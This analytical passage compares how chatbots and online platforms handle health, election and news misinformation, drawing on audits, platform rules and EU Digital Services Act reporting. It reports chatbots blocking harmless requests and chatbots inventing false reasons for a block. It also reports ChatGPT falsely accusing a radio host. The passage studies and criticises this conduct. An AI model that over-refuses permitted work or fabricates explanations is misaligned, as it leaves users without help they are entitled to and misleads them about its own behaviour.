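Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 17 per cent, ChatGPT in 40 per cent and Inflection's Pi in 57 per cent. Each product gave 30 answers, one for each of three versions of ten claims, so the difference between Claude and Gemini is only two answers. With so few answers, Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 per cent, and the choice of claims adds further uncertainty. The gap between Claude and Pi is too large to be due to chance alone.

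The results depend heavily on which claims are tested. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the share of answers that were either false or missing fell from 40 per cent in June 2025 to 25 per cent in July. Eleven products are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so the July claims were probably easier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in August. This difference may also reflect easier claims rather than better products. NewsGuard audited the same 11 products again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

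English-language results may also overstate how well the products withhold false claims. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* and found failure rates above 50 per cent in Russian and Chinese.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading one about every story, but never asked it to write falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, for instance, all six rejected the premise.

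### Voting questions, and how the products compare

Voting rules make a useful comparison because questions about them have correct answers, which officials have usually published. These answers are still difficult to get right because they vary by state or county and can change between elections.

In a test published in May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That rate covers elections in general and may differ for voting rules alone.

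Chatbots could also refer people to official sources more often. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI and found that accuracy was improving. But the products referred voters to their state's official election site less than half the time, according to States United's announcement of the study. By 20 October, ChatGPT was drawing on voting information that Democracy Works compiles with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This addresses outdated answers more directly than training the model to be cautious.

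Across the health and news tests, four products compare as follows. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Product | Wrote false health claims, Nov 2025 | Wrong on vaccines, Mar 2026 | Repeated false news claims, Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| Claude | 0% | – | 10% |
| Gemini | 64% | 2% | 17% |
| Copilot | 67% | 2–14% | About 35% |

The models changed between these dates, so readers can't use the table to rank the products. A good result in one column also doesn't reliably predict good results in the others. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote none of the false health claims but repeated false news claims in 40 per cent of its answers.

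### Refusal or correction

A refusal spreads no falsehood, but it leaves the person no better informed. Whether that is preferable to an answer depends on how often the answer would be right. Let p be the chance of a correct answer, b the good that a correct answer does and h the harm that a false one does. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, answering is better when

p × b > (1 − p) × h

On the vaccine questions, ChatGPT gave about six correct answers for every wrong one, and Gemini gave 44. ChatGPT should therefore answer such questions unless a false answer does more than about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. In the NewsGuard figures, however, the products gained only 14 corrections for every 17 new falsehoods, so the extra answers were worthwhile only if a correction did at least 1.2 times as much good as a falsehood did harm. NewsGuard used different claims in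 the two years, so this is only a rough guide.

The formula overrates refusals, because people who get one may look elsewhere. In the NPR experiment, the first page of search results failed to challenge a false story more often than chatbots did. The AI summaries that often appear above those results did worse than the links. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, which left users with the links.

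For the parent who asks about infertility, the evidence favours a correction over a refusal, because the facts are well established and the main chatbots usually get vaccine questions right. The correction should come early in the answer, since a worried parent might stop reading before reaching it. When NPR's testers asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI's answer presented it as a magazine's reporting and included doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph.

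*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* notes that debunking can reduce a false belief without protecting people against the next one. The tests above measured what chatbots wrote, not what readers believed afterwards. An experiment would show the effect on belief more directly if it randomly gave worried parents a refusal, a short correction or a longer explanation, then asked about their beliefs a month later.

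A product can refuse to write the persuasive post and correct the false claim in the same answer. Modi and colleagues counted either a refusal or a correction as a success, so their results don't show which products did both.

The dam rumour is different because the model may not have the information to correct it. The closest real case is ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. Even refusing to answer without explanation would be safer than denying the dam rumour in the same way, though less useful than telling residents that the report is unconfirmed and where to find official updates.

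Current scoring methods may discourage that answer. NewsGuard counts both false claims and non-responses as failures, and NPR required replies to a neutral question to begin with a direct and accurate yes or no. Those rules make sense for stories that fact-checkers have already proved false. But a developer that trained its model to score well under them might teach it to say yes or no about the dam when nobody yet knows. A test for emergencies would need some questions whose correct answer is that the facts are not yet known.

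## How enforcement on online platforms differs

Someone who gets a chatbot to write the persuasive vaccine post still has to publish it where parents will read it. This is usually an online platform, a service such as YouTube or Facebook that hosts and distributes what its users post. Platforms were dealing with false health claims years before chatbots became popular. AI companies copied much of their approach, but the two kinds of company still treat the same claim differently.

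| | Online platform | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the company judges | A post that other people can see | A request and an answer that normally only one person sees |
| When it acts | Mostly after the post is up | Mostly before or while the answer appears |
| Who finds violations | Software, staff, other users and outside organisations | Software and staff, seldom other users |
| What it can do | Remove, label, demote, cut advertising income, suspend | Refuse, rewrite, block, slow down, suspend |
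| What it tells the user | In the EU, its reasons and how to complain | Often only that it can't help |

### Public posts and private answers

An AI provider often has better evidence of what a user intends than an online platform does. If a propagandist asks for 200 versions of a post in different voices, the provider can see the plan in a single message. A platform may receive the same 200 posts from 200 accounts over several weeks, and has to work out that they are connected. But the platform has better evidence of the posts' effect, because it can count how many people viewed and shared each one.

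An AI provider can also stop a post from being created. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, note that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for campaign images before the 2024 US election. Nobody knows how many voters those images would have reached. YouTube, by contrast, can estimate exposure to rule-breaking videos by having reviewers check a random sample of views. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), about 15 in every 10,000 views in the second quarter of 2025 went to videos that broke the rules, excluding spam. AI providers could produce a similar figure by reviewing a random sample of answers.

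Software does most of the detection on online platforms, as it does in generative AI products. In the EU in the first half of 2025, automated systems detected 42.4 million of the 42.9 million items that YouTube acted on individually. Platforms also have readers who may report a false post, but these reports are most useful for catching what the software misses, such as a new rumour. A private chat lacks this check because its only reader is the person who asked for the post and has no reason to complain about it.

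### Why labels and demotion suit posts

James Grimmelmann's *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015) treats moderation as the governance of a community and names four techniques: excluding people, charging for participation, organising the content, and setting norms. Chatbot providers have versions of the first two in bans and usage limits. Organising and norm-setting work less well because chatbot users do not form a community. Forum members learn what the group expects by watching others get corrected, but chatbot users never see anyone else's conversation.

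Eric Goldman's *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021) argues that online services can respond in proportion to a violation instead of treating moderation as a choice between removing a post and leaving it up. Goldman collects many alternatives, which act on the content, the account, the content's visibility or the user's income. Three of them show why a chatbot has fewer options.

On a platform, a label warns the readers an author hopes to persuade. In a chatbot, the person who requests the vaccine post sees the disclaimer first and can delete it before publishing. A caveat works much better for the parent who asks a sincere question, because she is the audience. For images, the nearest equivalent to a lasting label is a hidden mark or a record of origin that the generator attaches to the file and a platform can later detect.

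Demotion means showing a post to fewer people without deleting it, but a private chat has no audience to reduce. A chatbot that searches the web can rank unreliable sites lower among its sources. This would help with the dam rumour, but it doesn't affect a post that the model writes from scratch.

Cutting off advertising income deters people who spread false claims for money. YouTube can do this because it shares income with creators. A chatbot user normally earns nothing from the conversation, so the provider has no payment to withhold. The supplement seller makes his money elsewhere, after the chatbot has given him his text.

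Even platforms use the milder remedies less than readers of Goldman's list might expect. Google counted 52.6 million actions that YouTube took on its own initiative in the EU in the first half of 2025. Almost 99 per cent of them restricted the visibility of content, a category that includes removal, and only 0.5 per cent restricted income.

### What labels and community notes achieve

Warning labels change what readers believe. In 2024 Cameron Martel and David Rand reported on 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent and willingness to share them by about 25 per cent. The labels also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less well. But Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when a service labels only some false headlines, readers become more likely to believe the unlabelled ones.

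Community notes, which X uses, rely on volunteers instead of professional fact-checkers. Volunteers write a short correction, which appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. This requirement makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but it also delays their appearance.

In 2025, Slaughter and colleagues measured the effect of that delay. After a note appeared, a post received about 46 per cent fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, so roughly three quarters of the reposting must have happened before the note arrived. A note under a false alarm about the dam might appear after most residents had fled. A chatbot's correction reaches the reader with the answer, without this delay, provided the model has the right information.

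### YouTube's health rule and its strikes

YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* is much more specific than any of the AI companies' rules. It forbids claims that contradict local health authorities on the prevention, transmission or treatment of particular conditions and that pose a serious risk of egregious harm. Its examples include promoting turpentine as a treatment, claiming that juicing works better than chemotherapy, and claiming that an approved vaccine causes infertility. The policy therefore explicitly prohibits the persuasive post.

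The exceptions are specific too. YouTube may allow a forbidden claim in a video that disputes or satirises it, in scientific or artistic work, or in a person's account of their own experience. The novelist's scene and the doctor's rebuttal would probably both qualify. A mother could describe what happened after her daughter's vaccination, but YouTube may still remove her channel if it repeatedly promotes false claims.

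YouTube avoids deciding medical questions itself by relying on health authorities, but this ties its rule to governments. In November 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. YouTube's policy still prohibits the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and the company warns that the policy may lag behind official guidance. An AI provider that copied the rule would depend on governments in the same way.

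The penalties follow a published scale:

1. For a first violation, YouTube removes the content and usually gives a warning. A user who takes a short training course can have the warning expire after 90 days.
2. If the user breaks the same policy again within those 90 days, the channel gets a strike. According to Google, the user then can't post for a week.
3. A second strike within 90 days of the first brings a two-week block.
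4. A third strike in the same period may end in permanent removal of the channel. YouTube adds that deleting the offending video does not remove the strike.

A platform can terminate a channel immediately for severe abuse. Most users can still predict their penalty from the scale of penalties, but they can't do so from OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of possible sanctions.

Platforms' rules on emergencies have been less stable. In May 2022 Twitter (now X) introduced a crisis misinformation policy for situations that threaten many people's lives, safety or health, starting with the war in Ukraine. It said it would stop recommending posts once it had evidence they were misleading, and put warnings in front of the most visible ones. These remedies suit the dam rumour, because Twitter could slow a doubtful report without deleting a warning that might prove true. YouTube has forbidden passing off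 old footage as a current event where this could cause serious harm. It also has an "Intelligence Desk" that monitors news, social media and user reports for new problems, according to YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's disinformation code.

### The retreat from fact-checking

YouTube's health rule was broader in December 2024, when its *Medical misinformation policy* also relied on the World Health Organization and had a separate category for denial. YouTube had removed both by June 2026. It announced the end of several Covid-19 rules in 2023 and has since retired the remaining rules that applied only to that disease.

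Other companies have gone further. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compares the risk reports that large platforms filed in the EU in 2024 and 2025. Meta had ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025 in favour of community notes. In its EU report, Meta still described fact-checking but gave it less prominence, and added that society does not agree on what misinformation is. In the parts of Google's report that Bernard reviewed, including those on YouTube, "misleading information" replaced the terms "misinformation" and "disinformation". LinkedIn no longer discussed its ban on contradicting major health organisations about vaccines.

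TikTok did the opposite, adding detail on fact-checking and a mention of Covid misinformation. Bernard also warns that a company may leave something out of a report just to shorten it. The changes to YouTube's policy are firmer evidence because the policy applies to users.

AI providers can't assume that a platform will catch what their products let through. On Facebook, for example, professional fact-checkers no longer review vaccine claims that American users post.

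### What 14 AI tools told their users

Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago made the most detailed comparison of the two systems from the user's side. Between September and December 2024, they collected the policies of 14 web-based tools for making text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Midjourney. They compared these policies with what earlier research had found about platforms.

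All 14 AI tools had rules against bypassing the system's restrictions, and all but NovelAI had rules covering harmful content, violations of others' rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent material. Twelve also had rules on what users do with the output later, although a company can hardly enforce these once the text has left its service. Eight prohibited users from passing off AI output as human work.

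The policies said much less about how the system worked or what a user could do about a mistake:

| What the policy described | Tools, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Users are ultimately liable for input and output | 12 |
| The company blocks, removes or blurs content | 10 |
| Automated detection | 7 |
| Human review | 5 |
| A way to report bad output, beyond copyright | 5 |
| A clear appeal, short of legal action | 5 |
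| Feedback on a blocked request or removed output | 3 |

Most of the appeals applied only to limits on accounts. A user whose request the system had wrongly blocked usually had no way to appeal. The image tool DreamStudio only suggested trying a different prompt.

That is sometimes reasonable. A removed video may have taken weeks to make, and its owner can't get the audience back by rephrasing the title. Someone whose prompt is blocked loses only a few seconds if the next attempt succeeds. But if the filter classifies every mention of vaccines and infertility as propaganda, rephrasing won't help a doctor who is writing a rebuttal, and the company may never learn of the error.

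The policies also gave little explanation of why the companies moderate at all, beyond general statements about safety. Platforms tend to explain this better. Some of the 14 policies have changed since 2024, so the counts describe the industry as it was then.

### What users reported on Reddit

Gao and colleagues also studied what people said about these restrictions on Reddit. They searched seven forums devoted to six tools for words such as "censor", "filter" and "appeal", and looked for posts about creative work, such as stories and pictures. They narrowed 5,185 posts down to 1,123 relevant ones by hand. They then closely analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, stopping there because new posts no longer raised new themes.

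Users of all six tools gave examples of the systems blocking malicious requests, such as requests for pornography, scams and hate speech. Some were grateful. One was glad that nobody could use the tool to fake evidence of adultery.

Most of the detailed findings concern failures:

- Users of five tools described harmless requests that the system blocked. One couldn't ask for a portrait using the word "headshot", presumably because of its violent meaning.
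- Users of five tools found the decisions inconsistent. Copilot's image generator refused a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but drew the wedding of two other comic-book heroes.
- Users of all six complained that the system ignored context, for example by treating violence in a medieval story as a real threat.
- Users of five got no useful explanation. Some asked the chatbot why it had blocked their picture, and it made up a reason.
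- Users of three found the written rules unclear, and users of three found appeals slow or useless. One waited five months to get an account back.

Chatbots can invent reasons why content was blocked, a problem that online platforms rarely have. When a separate filter blocks a picture, the chatbot may have no information about the decision but can still produce a plausible explanation. The provider could fix this by passing the filter's category to the model, or by showing a fixed message with the rule that applied.

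Some users changed their behaviour out of caution. One stopped trying ideas for fear of triggering warnings and eventually gave up the tool. A parent who has received a warning might also hesitate to ask about vaccines.

The study shows what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. People are more likely to post about a refusal that annoyed them than about one they thought fair, and discussions of ChatGPT far outnumbered those of Perplexity. The study counts tools, so "five of six" could rest on a handful of complaints about each. Creative work also differs from health questions, though the novelist's scene belongs in both groups.

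### When AI-made content reaches a platform

Some chatbot output is posted on online platforms, which have had to decide whether to treat it differently from other content. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the public pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven had explicit rules or measures for AI-made content, and the other 13 relied on their general rules.

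| Approach | Platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI-made posts | 25 |
| Require, encourage or add labels | 18 |
| Teach users about AI-made content or let them control it | 17 |
| Control the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limit earnings from AI-made content | 6 |
| Restrict AI-made posts even if otherwise acceptable | 5 |

Platforms most commonly apply the same rules to a false vaccine claim whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is sensible because the claim misleads parents equally in both cases, and the platform doesn't have to prove where the text came from.

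Unlike fact-check labels, AI labels show how content was made, not whether it is true. Six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, require users to disclose realistic AI-made material, and their rules mostly cover images, sound and video. A realistic AI-made video of a dam bursting would need a label on these platforms, but a persuasive AI-written post about vaccines probably would not.

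Nine platforms look for the hidden marks that image generators attach, and five use classifiers that estimate whether a machine made the content. Thirteen add labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal against a mistaken label. In an emergency, a resident's neighbours might ignore her genuine video of the dam if a platform had labelled it as AI-made.

A growing number of services both generate and distribute content. Seventeen of the 40 platforms offered their own AI tools, and ten used AI to summarise, search or produce content themselves. YouTube, for example, publishes AI summaries of videos. Several image generators, including Midjourney and Civitai, are closely tied to online communities where users share pictures. In the earlier study of AI tools, Gao and colleagues found that such services often use the single word "content" for prompts, output and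 posts, so users can't always tell which rule applies.

The clearest case is Grok on X, where a user can tag the chatbot under a post and get an answer that is also a public post. Thousands of people may see an error at once, as happened after the Bondi Beach shooting. But readers can also correct the reply in public, and X can label, demote or delete it like any other post. The company behind both services can then use those corrections to improve the model, while a provider whose chatbot's errors stay in private chats gets much less of this feedback.

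### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives platform users rights that most chatbot users lack. When a hosting service restricts a user's content or account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user a clear statement of reasons. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints about these decisions, and Article 21 lets users take disputes to an independent body. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database without undue delay.

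Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. They compared the counts in the database with those in the platforms' own reports for the same period. The two counts should match for actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms.

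| Platform | Actions in its own report | Actions in the public database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
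| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.2 million |

The database is fairly close to complete for the Meta platforms and Pinterest, but it lacks almost all of YouTube's actions. X also typically submitted its statements about a month late. Anyone who uses the database to compare how platforms treat users could therefore reach badly wrong conclusions.

Misinformation accounted for only 0.9 per cent of YouTube's enforcement actions in the first half of 2025 (482,860 of 52.6 million). The true share may be somewhat higher, because nearly 10 million of the actions were removals that followed the closure of a whole channel, and Google doesn't break these down by subject.

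Users in the EU made 489,532 complaints about YouTube in those six months, and YouTube changed its decision in about half of the cases it resolved. Most of these reversals concerned advertising income, which YouTube restricts as a precaution and expects creators to contest. Roughly one in ten appeals succeed at Anthropic, but those appeals concern whole accounts, so the two rates aren't comparable.

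The independent bodies have had little effect so far. They received 78 eligible complaints about YouTube and decided 12 on the merits, all against the company. A case typically took 151 days. YouTube carried out none of these decisions, which are not legally binding.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This status applies to search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as harm to public security, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. These duties can cover false statements that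 are legal, including many false claims about vaccines.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that OpenAI must undergo independent audits, publish a register of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers could use that data to study how often ChatGPT repeats health rumours, which outsiders can now test only with their own prompts. The Act also lets the Commission demand special measures from the largest services during a serious threat to public health or security.

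It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function fits this definition and has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. But ChatGPT often answers without searching, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". If the parent asks about infertility and ChatGPT looks up health authorities' websites, the new duties clearly apply to the answer she gets. If it answers from its training, they may not apply, and she might not notice the difference. ChatGPT would normally write the persuasive post without searching, so the duties may not apply there either.

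Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument for a wider reading. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. The same model writes answers with and without the web, so it would be odd to examine its errors only when it has used the web. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, and OpenAI could argue that a private chat is more like a message than a search. The Commission has not settled the question, but its supervision in 2027 will probably show which reading it prefers.

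Neither reading would give users a right to reasons for every refusal. Article 17 concerns restrictions on what users themselves provide, such as a post or a customised chatbot they publish, and there is no such item when the model declines to write something. The article fits an account ban much better.

AI companies' existing reports reflect this gap. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, customised GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. It explains how the company counts orders, notices and its own actions, but does not mention refusals by the model. It also counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures overstate how many people lost access.

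Anthropic's figures exclude the model's trained safeguards and the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers outside the Act, but include web addresses that its search supplier blocks at Anthropic's direction. A regulator could learn from these reports how a company treats accounts and links, but not how often its chatbot declines the parent's question. A count of refusals by subject, taken from a random sample of conversations, would provide that information without exposing anyone's chats.

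### Do AI companies owe stricter control because they produce the words?

People often argue that AI companies should control false claims more strictly than platforms do. The argument has three premises:

1. A chatbot's words come from the company, whereas posts on a platform come from its users.
2. A company bears more responsibility for harm from words it produces than from words it merely carries.
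3. The more responsibility a company bears for a harm, the more strictly it should control the words that cause it.

American law makes a similar distinction. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information. YouTube is therefore well protected if a user posts the vaccine claim, but it is doubtful that OpenAI would be protected if ChatGPT wrote it. Lacking this protection does not make a company liable, because someone who sues must still show a legal wrong, and much false speech about health is lawful.

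Whether a chatbot's words come from the company depends on the request. When the parent asks whether the vaccine causes infertility, the model supplies every claim in the answer. With the persuasive post, the user chooses the claim, the purpose and the audience, and the model works more like a ghostwriter. Most AI companies' terms make the user responsible for the output, which can settle who pays for damage but doesn't change who composed the text. Platforms now write some of their own content, so the contrast with chatbots is weaker than it was.

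Producing words plausibly brings more responsibility than carrying them, just as a newspaper answers for its editorials in a way that a newsagent does not. But a platform that recommends a false post to a million people does more than carry it, and may contribute more to the harm than the chatbot that drafted the post for one user.

The step from responsibility to stricter control is the weakest. Stricter control can mean more refusals, and an unnecessary refusal leaves the parent without a correct answer. If the company is responsible for what its model tells her, it has a reason to make the answer accurate, which may require better sources and fewer refusals.

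Critics of the argument also reply that a private answer harms no audience until someone posts it. For example, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters had suffered no damage.

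This argument works for the single persuasive post, because the user still has to publish it and a platform can then remove or label it. It fails for the parent, because she is the audience, and a wrong answer can lead her to refuse the vaccine without anyone posting anything. It also fails for a resident who asks whether the dam has burst, and for Grok's public replies, which have an audience immediately.

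The 200 versions harm nobody while they stay in a chat window, but the provider has the best chance to stop them because a platform will struggle to recognise 200 differently worded posts as one person's work. The reply also depends on platforms catching harmful posts, which is less certain now that they have withdrawn fact-checkers and rules.

The argument therefore justifies a stricter standard of accuracy when the model answers in its own voice, and stricter limits on producing false posts in bulk. It gives a provider no good reason to restrict a single draft that a careful platform would not remove. YouTube's rule would be a reasonable one to follow. It forbids the claim that an approved vaccine causes infertility, but makes exceptions for novelists, satirists and doctors.
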